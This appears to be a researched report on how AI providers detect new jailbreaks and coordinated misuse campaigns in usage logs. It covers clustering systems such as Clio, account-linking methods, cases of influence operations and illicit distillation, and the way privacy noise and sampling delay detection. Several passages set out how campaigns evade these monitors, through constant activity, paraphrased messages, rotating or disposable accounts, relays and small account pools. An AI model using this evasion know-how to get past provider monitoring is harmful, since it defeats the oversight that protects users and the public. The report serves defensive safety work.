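Clio's interface can colour clusters by how fast they are growing, but Tamkin and colleagues do not report testing this as an alarm. Growth is easy to measure within a single run, because the provider can cluster two weeks of conversations and count the conversations in each cluster by day. A live detector is harder because it has to assign new conversations to clusters as they arrive.

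One option is to rerun the clustering each day, but the clusters will change between runs. Yesterday's run might have put 900 requests for cover letters in one cluster, while today's splits 950 into clusters of 500 and 450. A detector that matched clusters by name could report that the first cluster had almost halved and that a new cluster of 450 had appeared, even though requests for cover letters had risen by only 50.

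In *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations*, Pattnayak, Chowdhuri and colleagues (2026) avoid this by keeping the old clusters and fitting new material into them. Their system handled 400 to 500 new chats a day from Oracle's cloud customers. For each new problem a customer describes, it finds the five clusters with the closest embeddings, and a language model chooses the best match. Unmatched problems stay in a pool until at least ten similar ones can form a new cluster. The system also merges clusters that have become nearly identical.

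A burst detector built on such a system would need to adjust its counts whenever the clusters changed. If the provider merges two clusters that each get 100 conversations an hour, the count will appear to double unless their histories are merged too. A new cluster starts with at least ten members, which may have taken weeks to collect, so the detector should count each one at the time the user sent it.

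Keeping old clusters can also hide a new jailbreak, because k-means assigns every conversation to the nearest centre, however far away it is. Pattnayak and colleagues consider splitting a cluster when its members' average distance from the centre is at least two standard deviations above its past average. But if 200 jailbreak prompts joined the role-play cluster of 5,000, and each was 30% further from the centre than a typical member, the average distance would rise by only about 1%.

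It may work better to pick out unfamiliar conversations before clustering them. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that does this on live traffic at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. It is part of a guardrail, a separate model that screens what users and the main model write. The novelty score of a conversation x is

s(x) = the average of (1 − cosine similarity) between x and its ten nearest training examples

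where cosine similarity is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and lower if they don't. The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the guardrail's own training data, then clusters them. Staff review any cluster that reaches 30 members and decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change or noise.

This is close to what a provider would need to detect new jailbreaks, but it doesn't measure how fast a cluster grows. A cluster reaches 30 members whether it gains one a day for a month or all 30 in an hour. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, about 100,000 would also pass the 99% cut-off each day even if nothing had changed.

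Ming and colleagues use the system only to find new harmful topics. Sangfor's staff still collect examples of new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums, because the researchers consider automatic detection unreliable for something so varied. They write that even new topics come to light mainly through customers.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look for new techniques in the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. Their detector checks whether any known attack method could explain the last ten prompts, and raises an alarm if none fits well for three steps in a row. In laboratory tests, its detection rate for unfamiliar methods was 46%, compared with 65% for a version that used the whole history. Every prompt in these tests was an attack, whereas a provider working from a usage log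 would first have to separate the attacks from millions of ordinary conversations.

Cluster counts, like counts of safety flags, can also jump when the provider updates a model. If a new version of the summarising model describes more conversations as role-play, the role-play cluster will suddenly grow. Such jumps are likely, since Tamkin and colleagues plan to keep moving Clio to the latest Claude models. A new embedding model would be even more disruptive, because its embeddings can't be compared with the old cluster centres.

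The provider could recognize such a false burst because many clusters would rise or fall at the moment of the update, while fingerprint counts, which use neither model, would stay the same. To get a consistent baseline, it could reprocess past conversations with the new software. If only the embedding model has changed, it can reuse any summaries it has kept, which saves most of the cost. Otherwise, reprocessing 30 days of the imagined assistant's traffic at Clio's 2024 prices would cost about $146,000.

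## How does a coordinated campaign differ from a prompt that spreads by itself?

When 500 people copy a jailbreak from a forum, the template is usually all their accounts have in common. They signed up at different times, ask for different things, and mostly go back to their usual requests afterwards. Accounts run by a single operator tend to share much more, such as a whole set of prompts, sign-up dates, payment cards or network addresses. To tell the two apart, a provider has to compare accounts with each other, which a burst detector doesn't do.

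Comparing accounts can also reveal a campaign that never causes a burst. Suppose an operator adds one account a day to the imagined assistant, and each account sends the same template ten times a day. Daily use of the template rises by ten each day and reaches 600 on day 60. EARS C1 uses the previous seven days as its baseline, which average 560, and would raise an alarm only above about 625. The alarm level stays about 25 above the count for as long as the rise continues.

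A detector with a fixed baseline would catch this campaign once it reached the provider's minimum for new phrases, which would be on day 20 if the minimum were 20 accounts. But if the operator also varied the wording, the detector would have no single phrase to count. The accounts might still become detectable over time, because each day adds to what they have in common.

### Linking accounts that behave alike

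*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco et al., 2020) describes a general method for finding groups of accounts that act together. The analyst starts with a guess about what the suspicious behaviour would look like and picks traces that would reveal it, such as shared phrases, URLs or images. The analyst then connects accounts that share traces, with stronger connections between accounts that share more, and deletes the weak connections. Accounts that are still connected form a suspected group. Deleting more connections reduces the number of innocent accounts accused but misses more coordinated ones.

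Timing can also be evidence of coordination. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a search for accounts spreading propaganda against the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation. The researchers linked accounts that had retweeted the same post within ten seconds of its publication.

In *CopyCatch*, Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) looked for fake Likes on Facebook using only who liked which page and when. They searched for "lockstep" behaviour, in which a group of users like the same pages at around the same times. A popular page might get a thousand Likes in an hour from unconnected people, but it would be very strange if the same thousand people then liked ten more pages together. The same reasoning applies to prompts, since the users who send a viral jailbreak at around the same time do so together only once, while accounts run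 by one operator do so repeatedly with different prompts.

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) presents SynchroTrap, which clusters accounts whose actions are only loosely synchronised. This would be useful for AI logs, because an operator's accounts might work through the same list of prompts several hours apart.

### An example with six accounts

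Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, use a simple formula for the strength of a link between two channels on the messaging app Telegram. If c is the number of matching pairs of messages, and the channels posted n₁ and n₂ messages in total, the strength is

w = c / √(n₁ · n₂)

Without the division, large news channels scored higher than the campaigns the researchers were looking for, because channels that cover the same events publish many similar posts.

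The table applies this formula to six invented accounts on an AI assistant. A, B and C belong to one operator, who sends the same four prompts from each. D, E and F belong to unrelated users. All six accounts also sent a viral jailbreak template once, as did 300 other accounts. A sent 8 different prompts that week, B sent 10, C sent 9 and D sent 40. The users behind E and F signed up just to try the jailbreak and sent nothing else.

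| Pair | Prompts in common | Strength | In common without the template | Strength without the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 0.56 | 4 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 5 | 0.59 | 4 | 0.53 |
| B and C | 5 | 0.53 | 4 | 0.47 |
| A and D | 1 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| A and E | 1 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| E and F | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

At first, the strongest link is between E and F, two unrelated accounts that get the highest possible score because everything they sent matches. A provider that banned accounts on this basis would mostly ban curious newcomers. Ignoring any prompt that more than, say, 50 accounts have sent removes the link between E and F and leaves A, B and C as the only group.

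This rule would also miss an operator whose accounts sent only the viral template. The provider would need other evidence to link those accounts, such as a shared payment card.

The provider also has to decide how many shared prompts are too many. *Pattern detection in bipartite networks* (2023) reviews methods for a similar problem in the social sciences, such as deciding whether two people belong to more of the same clubs than chance would explain. Suppose an assistant has 5 million accounts, and each sends 20 prompts drawn at random from a million common ones. Two given accounts would share an average of only 0.0004 prompts. But 5 million accounts form 12.5 trillion pairs, so chance alone would produce about 900,000 pairs with two prompts in common and about 100 with three, though probably none with four.

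Real users don't choose prompts at random. Classmates send the same homework questions, and colleagues share report templates. Four matching prompts would therefore be good evidence that two accounts are connected, but much weaker evidence of misuse.

### Starting from the damage

Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, work in the opposite direction. They first look for places where something has distorted the overall results, without looking at who was involved, and then check which accounts appear repeatedly in those places.

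Their main test uses Amazon reviews. They compare each block of 30 ratings with the product's usual ratings, using the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of stars by which ratings would have to move to turn one set into the other. Raising a fifth of the ratings by one star, for example, gives a distance of 0.2. Small samples never match the usual ratings exactly, so the method subtracts the distance that chance would produce:

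d = observed distance − distance expected by chance

An account's score is the sum of d over every block it took part in, counting a block twice if the account acted in it twice. An honest reviewer's positive and negative values should roughly cancel out. A reviewer who keeps appearing in distorted blocks builds up a high score.

Guo and colleagues added fake five-star reviews to historical data and varied how many reviews each fake account wrote. With one review per account, a random fake account outscored a random real reviewer 50.0% of the time, no better than chance. With 16 reviews per account, the figure rose to 79.7%.

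That improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because counting each account's reviews separated the two groups almost perfectly from two reviews upwards. A fairer test compared each fake account with an equally active clean one, so counting was useless, but the score still picked out the fake account 74.4% of the time. The method also seems to work well alongside account linking. On a mixture of campaign types, the better of the two methods alone ranked a fake account above a clean one 75.0% of the time, and combining them raised this to 87.4%.

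A simulation in the same paper shows that a campaign can avoid detection by running constantly. Guo and colleagues varied how much of the time the campaign ran while keeping its accounts' total activity about the same. When it ran 70% of the time, the score ranked its accounts above ordinary ones in 99.4% of comparisons. When it ran constantly, the figure fell to 50.7%. A constant campaign distorts every period, so ordinary users are active in distorted periods as often as the campaign's accounts are.

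An AI provider could try something similar by treating a topic cluster as the product and a safety score as the star rating. Tamkin and colleagues, for example, had a model rate conversations from 1 to 5 by how concerning they were. Nobody appears to have published a test of this method on a usage log.

### What Anthropic found with Clio

Clio, Anthropic's system for clustering conversations by meaning, has found coordinated accounts without measuring links between them. When conversations from many accounts fall into one unusually specific cluster, that suggests the accounts are connected. Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases.

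One example is a group of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to produce spam. They all asked for search-engine keywords on a single topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so even an accurate classifier would have had nothing to flag if it judged conversations one at a time.

Anthropic removed the accounts that shared one prompt structure for sexual role-play because they were coordinated. Their conversations also broke the rules, but Anthropic says it doesn't generally remove an account for a single violation of this kind.

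In the third case, volume was an important clue. Clio showed heavy traffic from several accounts that seemed to be breaking the rules, and investigators found that the owners were reselling access to Claude.

A small team reviewed the suspicious clusters by hand, and Anthropic did not ban anyone automatically because of a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless, so the three successes are little evidence of how often Clio would lead investigators to innocent users.

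### How other campaigns came to light

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes nine influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. Two of the nine investigations began with outside tips. One tip came from the research project All Eyes on Wagner and was about a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI had noticed repeat offenders on its own platform, and its tip led Anthropic to a campaign in Kenya.

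Anthropic found the other seven through its own detection systems and investigations. It doesn't credit any of the nine discoveries to a sudden rise in usage. It chose these cases because they were notable, so they may not be typical. Anthropic is similarly general about how it found 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, citing automated safeguards and investigations.

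Anthropic describes removing a single Claude account in five of the nine influence operations. The networks of fake accounts were on other platforms. For example, a French advertising agency used one Claude account to write for about 70 fake news websites, which more than 250 fake commenters promoted on X. The websites shared hosting, and on one day they published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. An analyst of the websites or X could have linked them by timing. In Claude's usage log, the operation would have looked like one busy customer, so comparing accounts would not have helped.

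A campaign in Bangladesh looked more like the ones that linking methods can find. One person rotated through 29 Claude accounts, using a program that asked for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three fake news stories and 15 image prompts. Those requests would be recognisable whichever account sent them. Anthropic expected the person to return with new accounts, so it built detectors based on the operation's behaviour.

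Standing instructions can also connect accounts. In an operation aligned with an Iranian opposition group, the accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination, but their users worked on the same AI agent platform, with the same playbook in every workspace. Across the influence operations, Anthropic found that some users had loaded nearly identical instruction files into hundreds of sessions. Near-duplicate text fingerprinting works well on long files like these because they stay the same while the requests change.

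High volume doesn't always make misuse obvious. A studio that ran more than 20 dating apps used Claude to play over 4,700 fake people, who exchanged about 2.36 million messages with users in two weeks. To Claude, each exchange looked like ordinary companion role-play, much as each request for keywords had looked harmless in the spam case. The deception was in what the studio told its customers, who thought they were talking to humans.

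### Illicit distillation

Distillation is a common and legitimate technique for training a smaller "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher" model. Anthropic calls it illicit when a company secretly queries somebody else's model on an industrial scale to train a rival. According to Anthropic, OpenAI has been drawing attention to this practice since early 2025, and Google published a tracker of it in 2026.

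Anthropic says it has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February 2026. It has published only its own evidence, and Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) presents the findings as accusations. The figures in the table are Anthropic's, except for those in the last column, which assume every account was active every day.

| Company | Requests | Accounts | Period | Requests per account per day |
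|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | Peak day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | Ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Ten days | About 6 |

An account that sends 860 requests a day could easily attract attention on its own. But an ordinary person might send six a day, so no sensible limit on individual accounts would catch Moonshot's traffic. The provider would have to notice that thousands of accounts were connected.

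The text of the requests would probably help more in Alibaba's case than in Moonshot's. Anthropic says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. A provider that counted repeated text could have found the same wording up to 3 million times a day, and a burst detector might have caught the start of the campaign if the requests began suddenly. Moonshot was forwarding its own customers' questions, which would have varied as much as any other traffic.

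Anthropic uses account metadata and other signs of irregular activity to identify networks of accounts, then tries to work out which organisation is behind them. It also uses classifiers to look for attempts to extract Claude's abilities. Identifying the organisation matters because it can replace banned accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linked accounts did not always have the same customer.

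### When one account has many users

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays, services that pass users' requests on to AI companies. The user pays the relay, which controls where the request goes. The AI company may see only the relay's account.

A relay can therefore make many people look like one user. Anthropic investigated an account that had been used to help write a grant application for virus research and found that more than a dozen unrelated customers shared it. Together they had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A monitor that judged the account as a whole would have mixed the grant application with the other customers' requests.

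A relay can also make a viral jailbreak look like a coordinated campaign. Suppose a jailbreak had spread among users of Moonshot's Kimi model while Moonshot was forwarding their requests to Claude. Copies of the jailbreak would have reached Anthropic through a pool of linked accounts, even though the people who sent them didn't know each other.

Providers can respond by detecting the relay itself instead of trying to identify each of its customers. In the grant application case, the account logged in through proxies (intermediate servers that hide a user's address) that a banned group of accounts had also used. Anthropic can also require people to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale, and it bans the accounts of those who don't. This may stop the resale without revealing whether any particular customer was dangerous.

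### When a model rewrites every message

Language models make it easy to say the same thing in many different ways. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested how much this matters by adding artificial campaigns of 5 to 20 channels to real Telegram data. A language model wrote the campaigns' messages, which were based on fictional stories.

A detector that looked for identical text found copied messages perfectly but did no better than chance once each channel had its own version of the message. A detector based on timing ranked campaign channels above ordinary ones at least 95% of the time when the campaign channels posted together, but fell to about chance when they posted hours apart.

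Comparing meaning worked much better. It found every campaign in which each channel posted its message four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But when each channel posted only one vague message a day, at most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

Lowering the threshold enough to find 80% of the channels in the quietest campaign made the detector flag 16.6% of ordinary channels too. Most of these false alarms were channels that repeat the same sources. For example, the detector wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and its allies, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels. A detector for an AI assistant might similarly flag a school or company whose members all use the same prompts.

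An AI provider has an advantage over a social network because its log can contain the instructions that produced the varied text. The operator in Kenya asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that looked like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary people. The tweets might share little wording on X, but each batch came from one request in Claude's log. If operators start to vary their instructions too, the provider will have to rely more on account records and on similarities in meaning between requests.

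### When accounts are disposable

Monitoring by account can catch misuse that someone has divided into harmless-looking requests. But Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that it depends on a stable identifier and that users may change accounts to avoid it. Guo and colleagues exclude free, disposable accounts from their method because an account that appears only once has no history to add up.

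Account switching is common in software that repackages free AI access. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 513 such public projects and traced 1,588 routes to AI services. On 304 of those routes (19.1%), the software could choose or rotate between accounts. They also cite an analysis by the payment company Stripe, which suspected multi-account abuse in 7.4% of customer sign-ups at AI companies. Most of these people presumably want free usage, not jailbreaks, so finding linked accounts is only the first step in an investigation.

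Hou and colleagues recommend that providers check whether each request is eligible for free access, limit the reuse of login credentials, and watch for groups of accounts that use up free allowances together. Bans alone may not stop an operator for long. Anthropic banned the accounts behind one research platform that was evading the company's regional restrictions, and the operator returned within days.

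Identity checks and payment requirements make each new account more expensive. Guo and colleagues point out that an operator who has to pay for accounts has a reason to use each one many times. The longer an account stays in use, the more it is likely to have in common with the operator's other accounts.

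## How much can be seen under privacy limits?

Burst detectors and account-linking methods work best when an analyst can count every conversation and trace each one to an account. AI companies restrict both, to a degree that depends on why the analyst is looking. At Anthropic, whose system is the best documented, researchers see only summaries that have passed through privacy filters, though a small number of safety staff can trace results to accounts. Some customers have agreements under which the company keeps no conversations, so nobody can search their past traffic for bursts.

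### What researchers can see

Clio, Anthropic's clustering system, has four privacy layers. The model that summarises each conversation is instructed to leave out private information. Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. The model that describes the remaining clusters is also instructed to leave out private information, and another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains it.

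Tamkin and colleagues tested these layers on 5,000 conversations. A model rated about 10% of the raw conversations as revealing a person, small group or organisation. The figure fell to 1.5% for the summaries and to zero for the cluster descriptions. The model rated 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

The filters also remove evidence that would help an investigator. Tamkin and colleagues count a detail as private if it could identify a specific organisation, even a business with 15 staff, so the filters should remove the name of a company that runs a spam campaign. Clio also doesn't support analysis by location, so a researcher can't use it to check whether the accounts in a burst come from one country or several.

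Outside researchers see slightly less. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The teams received descriptions of the resulting clusters and their sizes, but no conversations.

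These teams would have had trouble finding a new jailbreak. Anthropic shared most of the clusters that showed misuse, but withheld details of how users got around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed for each team. Each study also had its own random sample and time window, and Anthropic relies on that separation to protect users. It would reconsider its privacy analysis before supporting studies that follow usage over time, as burst detection must.

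When researchers find misuse in a study, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its safeguards staff, who can investigate with fewer restrictions.

### What safety staff can see

For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. These investigations also include some traffic from customers' own software, which the published research leaves out.

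Tamkin and colleagues describe two occasions when Anthropic used Clio to look for problems that nobody had predicted. In October 2024, the company released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and staff ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability. Before the US elections that November, they had Claude pick out conversations about American politics, then clustered them. Some clusters led staff to run Clio again, do a limited manual review and remove accounts.

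Choosing a topic first makes a burst easier to find because it removes most of the background traffic, but staff have to know which topic to choose. Clio can also run on a random sample of all traffic, but a small burst is then easy to miss. Tamkin and colleagues used 500,000 conversations from a two-week period to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. The imagined assistant handles 140 million conversations in two weeks, so a sample of that size would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 200 copies of a template that people pasted in an hour. Removing the minimum cluster size wouldn't help, because it can't recover conversations that weren't sampled.

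### Records that expire

A detector also needs past counts for its baseline. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a chat from a consumer plan or a business customer, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default.

These rules preserve records of misuse that a provider already recognises. A successful new jailbreak may not trigger a flag, and its early uses would then be deleted along with ordinary conversations. Clio found that 31% of unrestricted role-play conversations were flagged. At that rate, a two-year archive of flagged chats would miss most such conversations.

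A provider can delete conversations and still keep daily counts of the features it was already tracking, such as safety flags or known templates. But if an unfamiliar phrase bursts today, the provider can only look for earlier uses in the text it still has. If it kept text for only 30 days, it couldn't tell a new jailbreak from one that was popular last year.

Clio excludes some accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. Suppose a fifth of the imagined assistant's traffic came from such customers. If 200 people spread evenly across the service each pasted the same template, the log would still contain about 160 copies, more than enough to trigger an alarm. But if all 200 worked for one of those customers, the log would contain none. A provider could perhaps count phrases as requests arrive and then discard the text, if its agreements allowed that.

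### How differential privacy works

Clio's filters depend on language models following instructions. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the standard definition. Let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record, and let M be the process that turns a dataset into a published result. Then for any set of results E,

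Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much the two probabilities can differ. With ε = 0.1, adding one conversation can make a result at most about 11% more likely. With ε = 1, it can make the result up to 2.7 times as likely, and with ε = 10, up to about 22,000 times as likely. The other term, δ (delta), allows a very small chance of exceeding that limit and is often set to one in a million or zero.

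The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution. If one record can change the count by at most Δ, the probability density of noise y is

p(y) = (ε / 2Δ) · e^(−ε|y|/Δ)

The noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its standard deviation is √2 · Δ/ε. Halving the privacy budget ε therefore doubles the standard deviation.

The phrase normally appears in 100 conversations a day on the imagined assistant, with a standard deviation of 10. If each conversation can add at most one to the count, Δ is 1, and the combined standard deviation of the count and the added noise is √(100 + 2/ε²). Without added noise, an alarm set at three standard deviations needs about 31 extra uses.

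This works only if the analyst has already chosen the phrase. When a private system looks for new keywords, it has to hide those that only a few people have used, since listing one could reveal who used it. One method adds noise to each keyword's count and publishes the keyword only if the noisy count is above a threshold. If each conversation can contribute c keywords, the threshold is roughly c + (c/ε) · ln(c/δ). The last column of the table assumes five keywords per conversation and a δ of one in a million.

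| Budget ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Extra daily uses needed for an alarm on a known phrase | Uses before a new keyword has an even chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 31 | 13 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 31 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 52 | 776 |
| 0.04 | 35 | 110 | 1,933 |

Noise is a small problem for known phrases, even with a strict privacy budget. It is much more serious for unfamiliar phrases, which a detector needs to find when a new jailbreak appears.

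Counting every phrase in a long prompt also requires adding a lot of noise. A 300-word template contains 298 three-word phrases, so one conversation can change 298 counts. Protecting them all with a total privacy budget of 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 420 on each count. Liu and colleagues avoid this by taking at most five keywords from each conversation.

### When counts come out every day

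A burst detector needs a new count every day or hour. If each conversation belongs to only one day, publishing a noisy count every day doesn't weaken the protection for any single conversation. But a person who uses the same phrase every day has much weaker protection, because each count reveals a little more about them.

To protect a person, the privacy budgets for all the counts that person might affect have to add up to the chosen total. A total of 1 for a year of daily counts leaves 1/365 for each day. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 516, and the alarm goes off only at around 1,550 extra uses a day instead of 31. If the provider publishes hourly counts, the standard deviation is about 12,400, which is three thousand times the phrase's normal hourly count.

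The method suggested earlier for measuring spread, which counts each account only the first time it uses a phrase, also solves much of this problem. For each phrase, an account can then change only one daily count in the year, so a budget of 1 again adds noise of only 1.4. But an account may use thousands of phrases in a year, so the provider would have to limit how many it counts per account. The method would also miss a second wave of use by the same accounts.

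Privacy noise also builds up in the running totals that CUSUM relies on. Over a year of hourly counts, the noise in the total reaches a standard deviation of about 130, even if each count has a privacy budget of 1 and each account appears only once. A well-known alternative is to publish noisy totals for single hours, pairs of hours, blocks of four and so on. Any running total within the year can then be calculated from at most 13 blocks. Each use belongs to up to 14 blocks, so each block needs more noise, but the standard deviation of the running total never exceeds about 71.

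In their published tests, Liu and colleagues used a fixed collection of conversations and protected each conversation separately. They leave live use and protection of a person's whole history to future work.

### What Urania loses

Urania is Google's attempt to produce summaries like Clio's with a formal privacy guarantee. It clusters conversations using a differentially private version of k-means, adds noise to the cluster sizes and drops clusters that appear too small. For each sampled conversation, a model then picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and gives the most common keywords to another model, which writes the cluster's description without seeing any conversations.

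Liu and colleagues ran Urania on the public LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations and compared its topics with those from a simplified copy of Clio. Every row below except the first, which had no privacy limit, also used a privacy budget of 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for choosing the keyword list.

| Budget for clustering | Budget for keyword counts | Topics in common with the unprotected system |
|---|---|---|
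| Unlimited | Unlimited | 90.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 72.3% |
| 8 | 4 | 46.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 27.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 in the second row to 300 in the last. Even the last row's total budget of 5 gives only a loose guarantee, since e⁵ is about 148.

The remaining descriptions were no worse than those from the unprotected system. A language model comparing the two picked Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. Urania can describe popular uses well while omitting most of the less popular ones. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which kinds of conversation it left out. They partly blame the private clustering method, which puts many cluster centres far from any real conversations when the privacy budget is small.

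The keyword list also makes new jailbreaks harder to detect. Even if a new template had its own cluster, Urania could describe it only with words already on the list. An analyst might see a cluster about fiction and characters, with no sign that its conversations shared a new way of getting past the safeguards.

### What CALLIOPE improves

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) replaces private k-means with a language model. The model writes a summary and five keywords for each document. CALLIOPE publishes only the keywords whose noisy counts pass a threshold, and the model uses them to propose a set of topics. The model then assigns each summary to a topic and repeats the process to find narrower topics.

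Cohen and colleagues compared CALLIOPE with Urania at privacy budgets of 0.1, 1 and 10, and CALLIOPE did better even though Urania actually had twice the stated budget. With small budgets, Urania could no longer produce a reasonable number of clusters or describe them well, while CALLIOPE got worse more gradually. A model judge was much better at matching CALLIOPE's descriptions to the right documents than Urania's. The two systems did about equally well when the judge had to spot a document from a different cluster.

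None of the six test collections contained conversations with a general-purpose AI assistant. They included banking questions, film reviews, tweets and news articles, most with fairly stable subjects. CALLIOPE also cost more to run than Urania: about $175 compared with $40 on the largest collection, which has over a million short requests.

CALLIOPE's gradual decline could mislead someone looking for new jailbreaks. If no keywords pass the threshold, the model can still propose topics from its general knowledge. These might fit ordinary traffic well, but they wouldn't include a jailbreak that was new to the model.

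Cohen and colleagues see live data as an unsolved problem. A live version, like a burst detector, would need to add topics as they emerge without using up its privacy budget, and distinguish new trends from the noise added to protect users.

### Viral trends in Gemini images

Google has used Urania to study one kind of viral activity on a real assistant. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM…*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini over 90 days in early 2026. The published statistics had a combined privacy budget of at most 0.04 per conversation, and the researchers removed clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

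They describe 375 clusters of social and viral use, some of them very specific, such as putting people in Brazil football shirts or showing them crying with celebrities in a convenience store at night. This is good evidence that a widely copied idea can stay recognisable under differential privacy, even when nobody reads the individual prompts.

But the researchers reviewed clusters of recreational use and kept those that matched trends they already knew about from the press, social media and blogs, so the study didn't test whether they could detect trends without knowing about them beforehand. This method would have missed a trend that had spread only in private groups. They also combined all 90 days of data, so the clusters don't show when a trend began or how soon a detector could have found it.

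The budget of 0.04 seems surprisingly strict, given how much Urania lost with a total of 5. Random sampling may explain part of the difference. If each conversation has a probability q of entering the sample, a process with budget ε inside the sample has an overall budget of

ε(total) = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

For example, if the sampling rate q is one in a thousand, a privacy budget of 3.7 inside the sample becomes about 0.04 overall. Any given conversation is probably not in the sample, which protects the person who wrote it.

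The study also used a sample, so 50 conversations in it could represent far more on the service. Gemini users had made more than 50 billion images by May 2026. A trend that just passed the minimum may therefore have involved many thousands of people, far too many for a safety team that wants to catch a jailbreak early.

### The cost in delay

Sampling and minimum cluster sizes can delay a warning. For the phrase that normally appears 100 times a day, 31 extra uses are enough to trigger an alarm with full daily counts. In a 1% sample, the phrase normally appears once a day, and a cluster with a minimum size of 50 would become visible only when the phrase reached about 5,000 daily uses on the whole service, about 4,900 more than normal.

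If the extra uses keep doubling, they have to double about seven more times after the first alarm. The table shows the delay if they double every day and if they grow by 14% a day, the rate in the earlier example of a template spreading over 23 days.

| What the analyst can count | Extra uses a day needed | Delay if use doubles daily | Delay at 14% growth a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every conversation | 31 | None | None |
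| Every conversation, with a privacy budget of 0.04 | 110 | 2 days | 10 days |
| A 1% sample with no minimum | 400 | 4 days | 20 days |
| A 10% sample with a minimum of 50 | 400 | 4 days | 20 days |
| A 1% sample with a minimum of 50 | 4,900 | 7 days | 39 days |

The jailbreak in the earlier example levelled off at 400 uses a day, so it would never appear in the last view. A larger sample would help more than adjusting the alarm. At a minimum of 50, increasing the sample from 1% to 10% roughly halves the delay for both growth rates.

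Another option is to cluster a week of conversations at a time. A jailbreak would then need 5,000 uses in a week, rather than in a single day, to meet the minimum. At 14% growth, a detector run daily on the previous seven days would find the jailbreak after about 26 days instead of 39. If use doubled daily, it would find the jailbreak only about a day sooner, because most of the week's uses would have happened in the last two days.

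These estimates are optimistic because they assume all the copies end up in one cluster. If the copies are scattered across 40 topic clusters, each cluster has to reach the minimum separately.

### Why small campaigns stay hidden

A minimum cluster size delays the discovery of a viral jailbreak, but it can hide a small campaign permanently. Suppose someone runs 29 accounts, as the operator in Bangladesh did, and sends 200 requests a day from each, while 5,800 independent people each use a viral jailbreak once that day. Both produce the same traffic, so a 1% sample would contain about 58 conversations from each.

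The sampled viral conversations would come from 58 accounts, enough to pass a minimum of 50. The sampled campaign conversations would come from about 25 accounts, which is too few. Even if the operator sent ten times as many requests, the number of accounts could not exceed 29. A viral jailbreak becomes easier to see as it spreads because more accounts use it, but an operator can increase a campaign's traffic without adding accounts.

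*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested for privacy leaks using 3,000 artificial conversations, many containing planted details such as email addresses. When summaries quoted users directly, 50 of the 52 clusters with planted details revealed at least one. A minimum of 25 conversations per cluster, which removes small groups, and a filter for recognisable personal details together stopped every leak that the test could measure.

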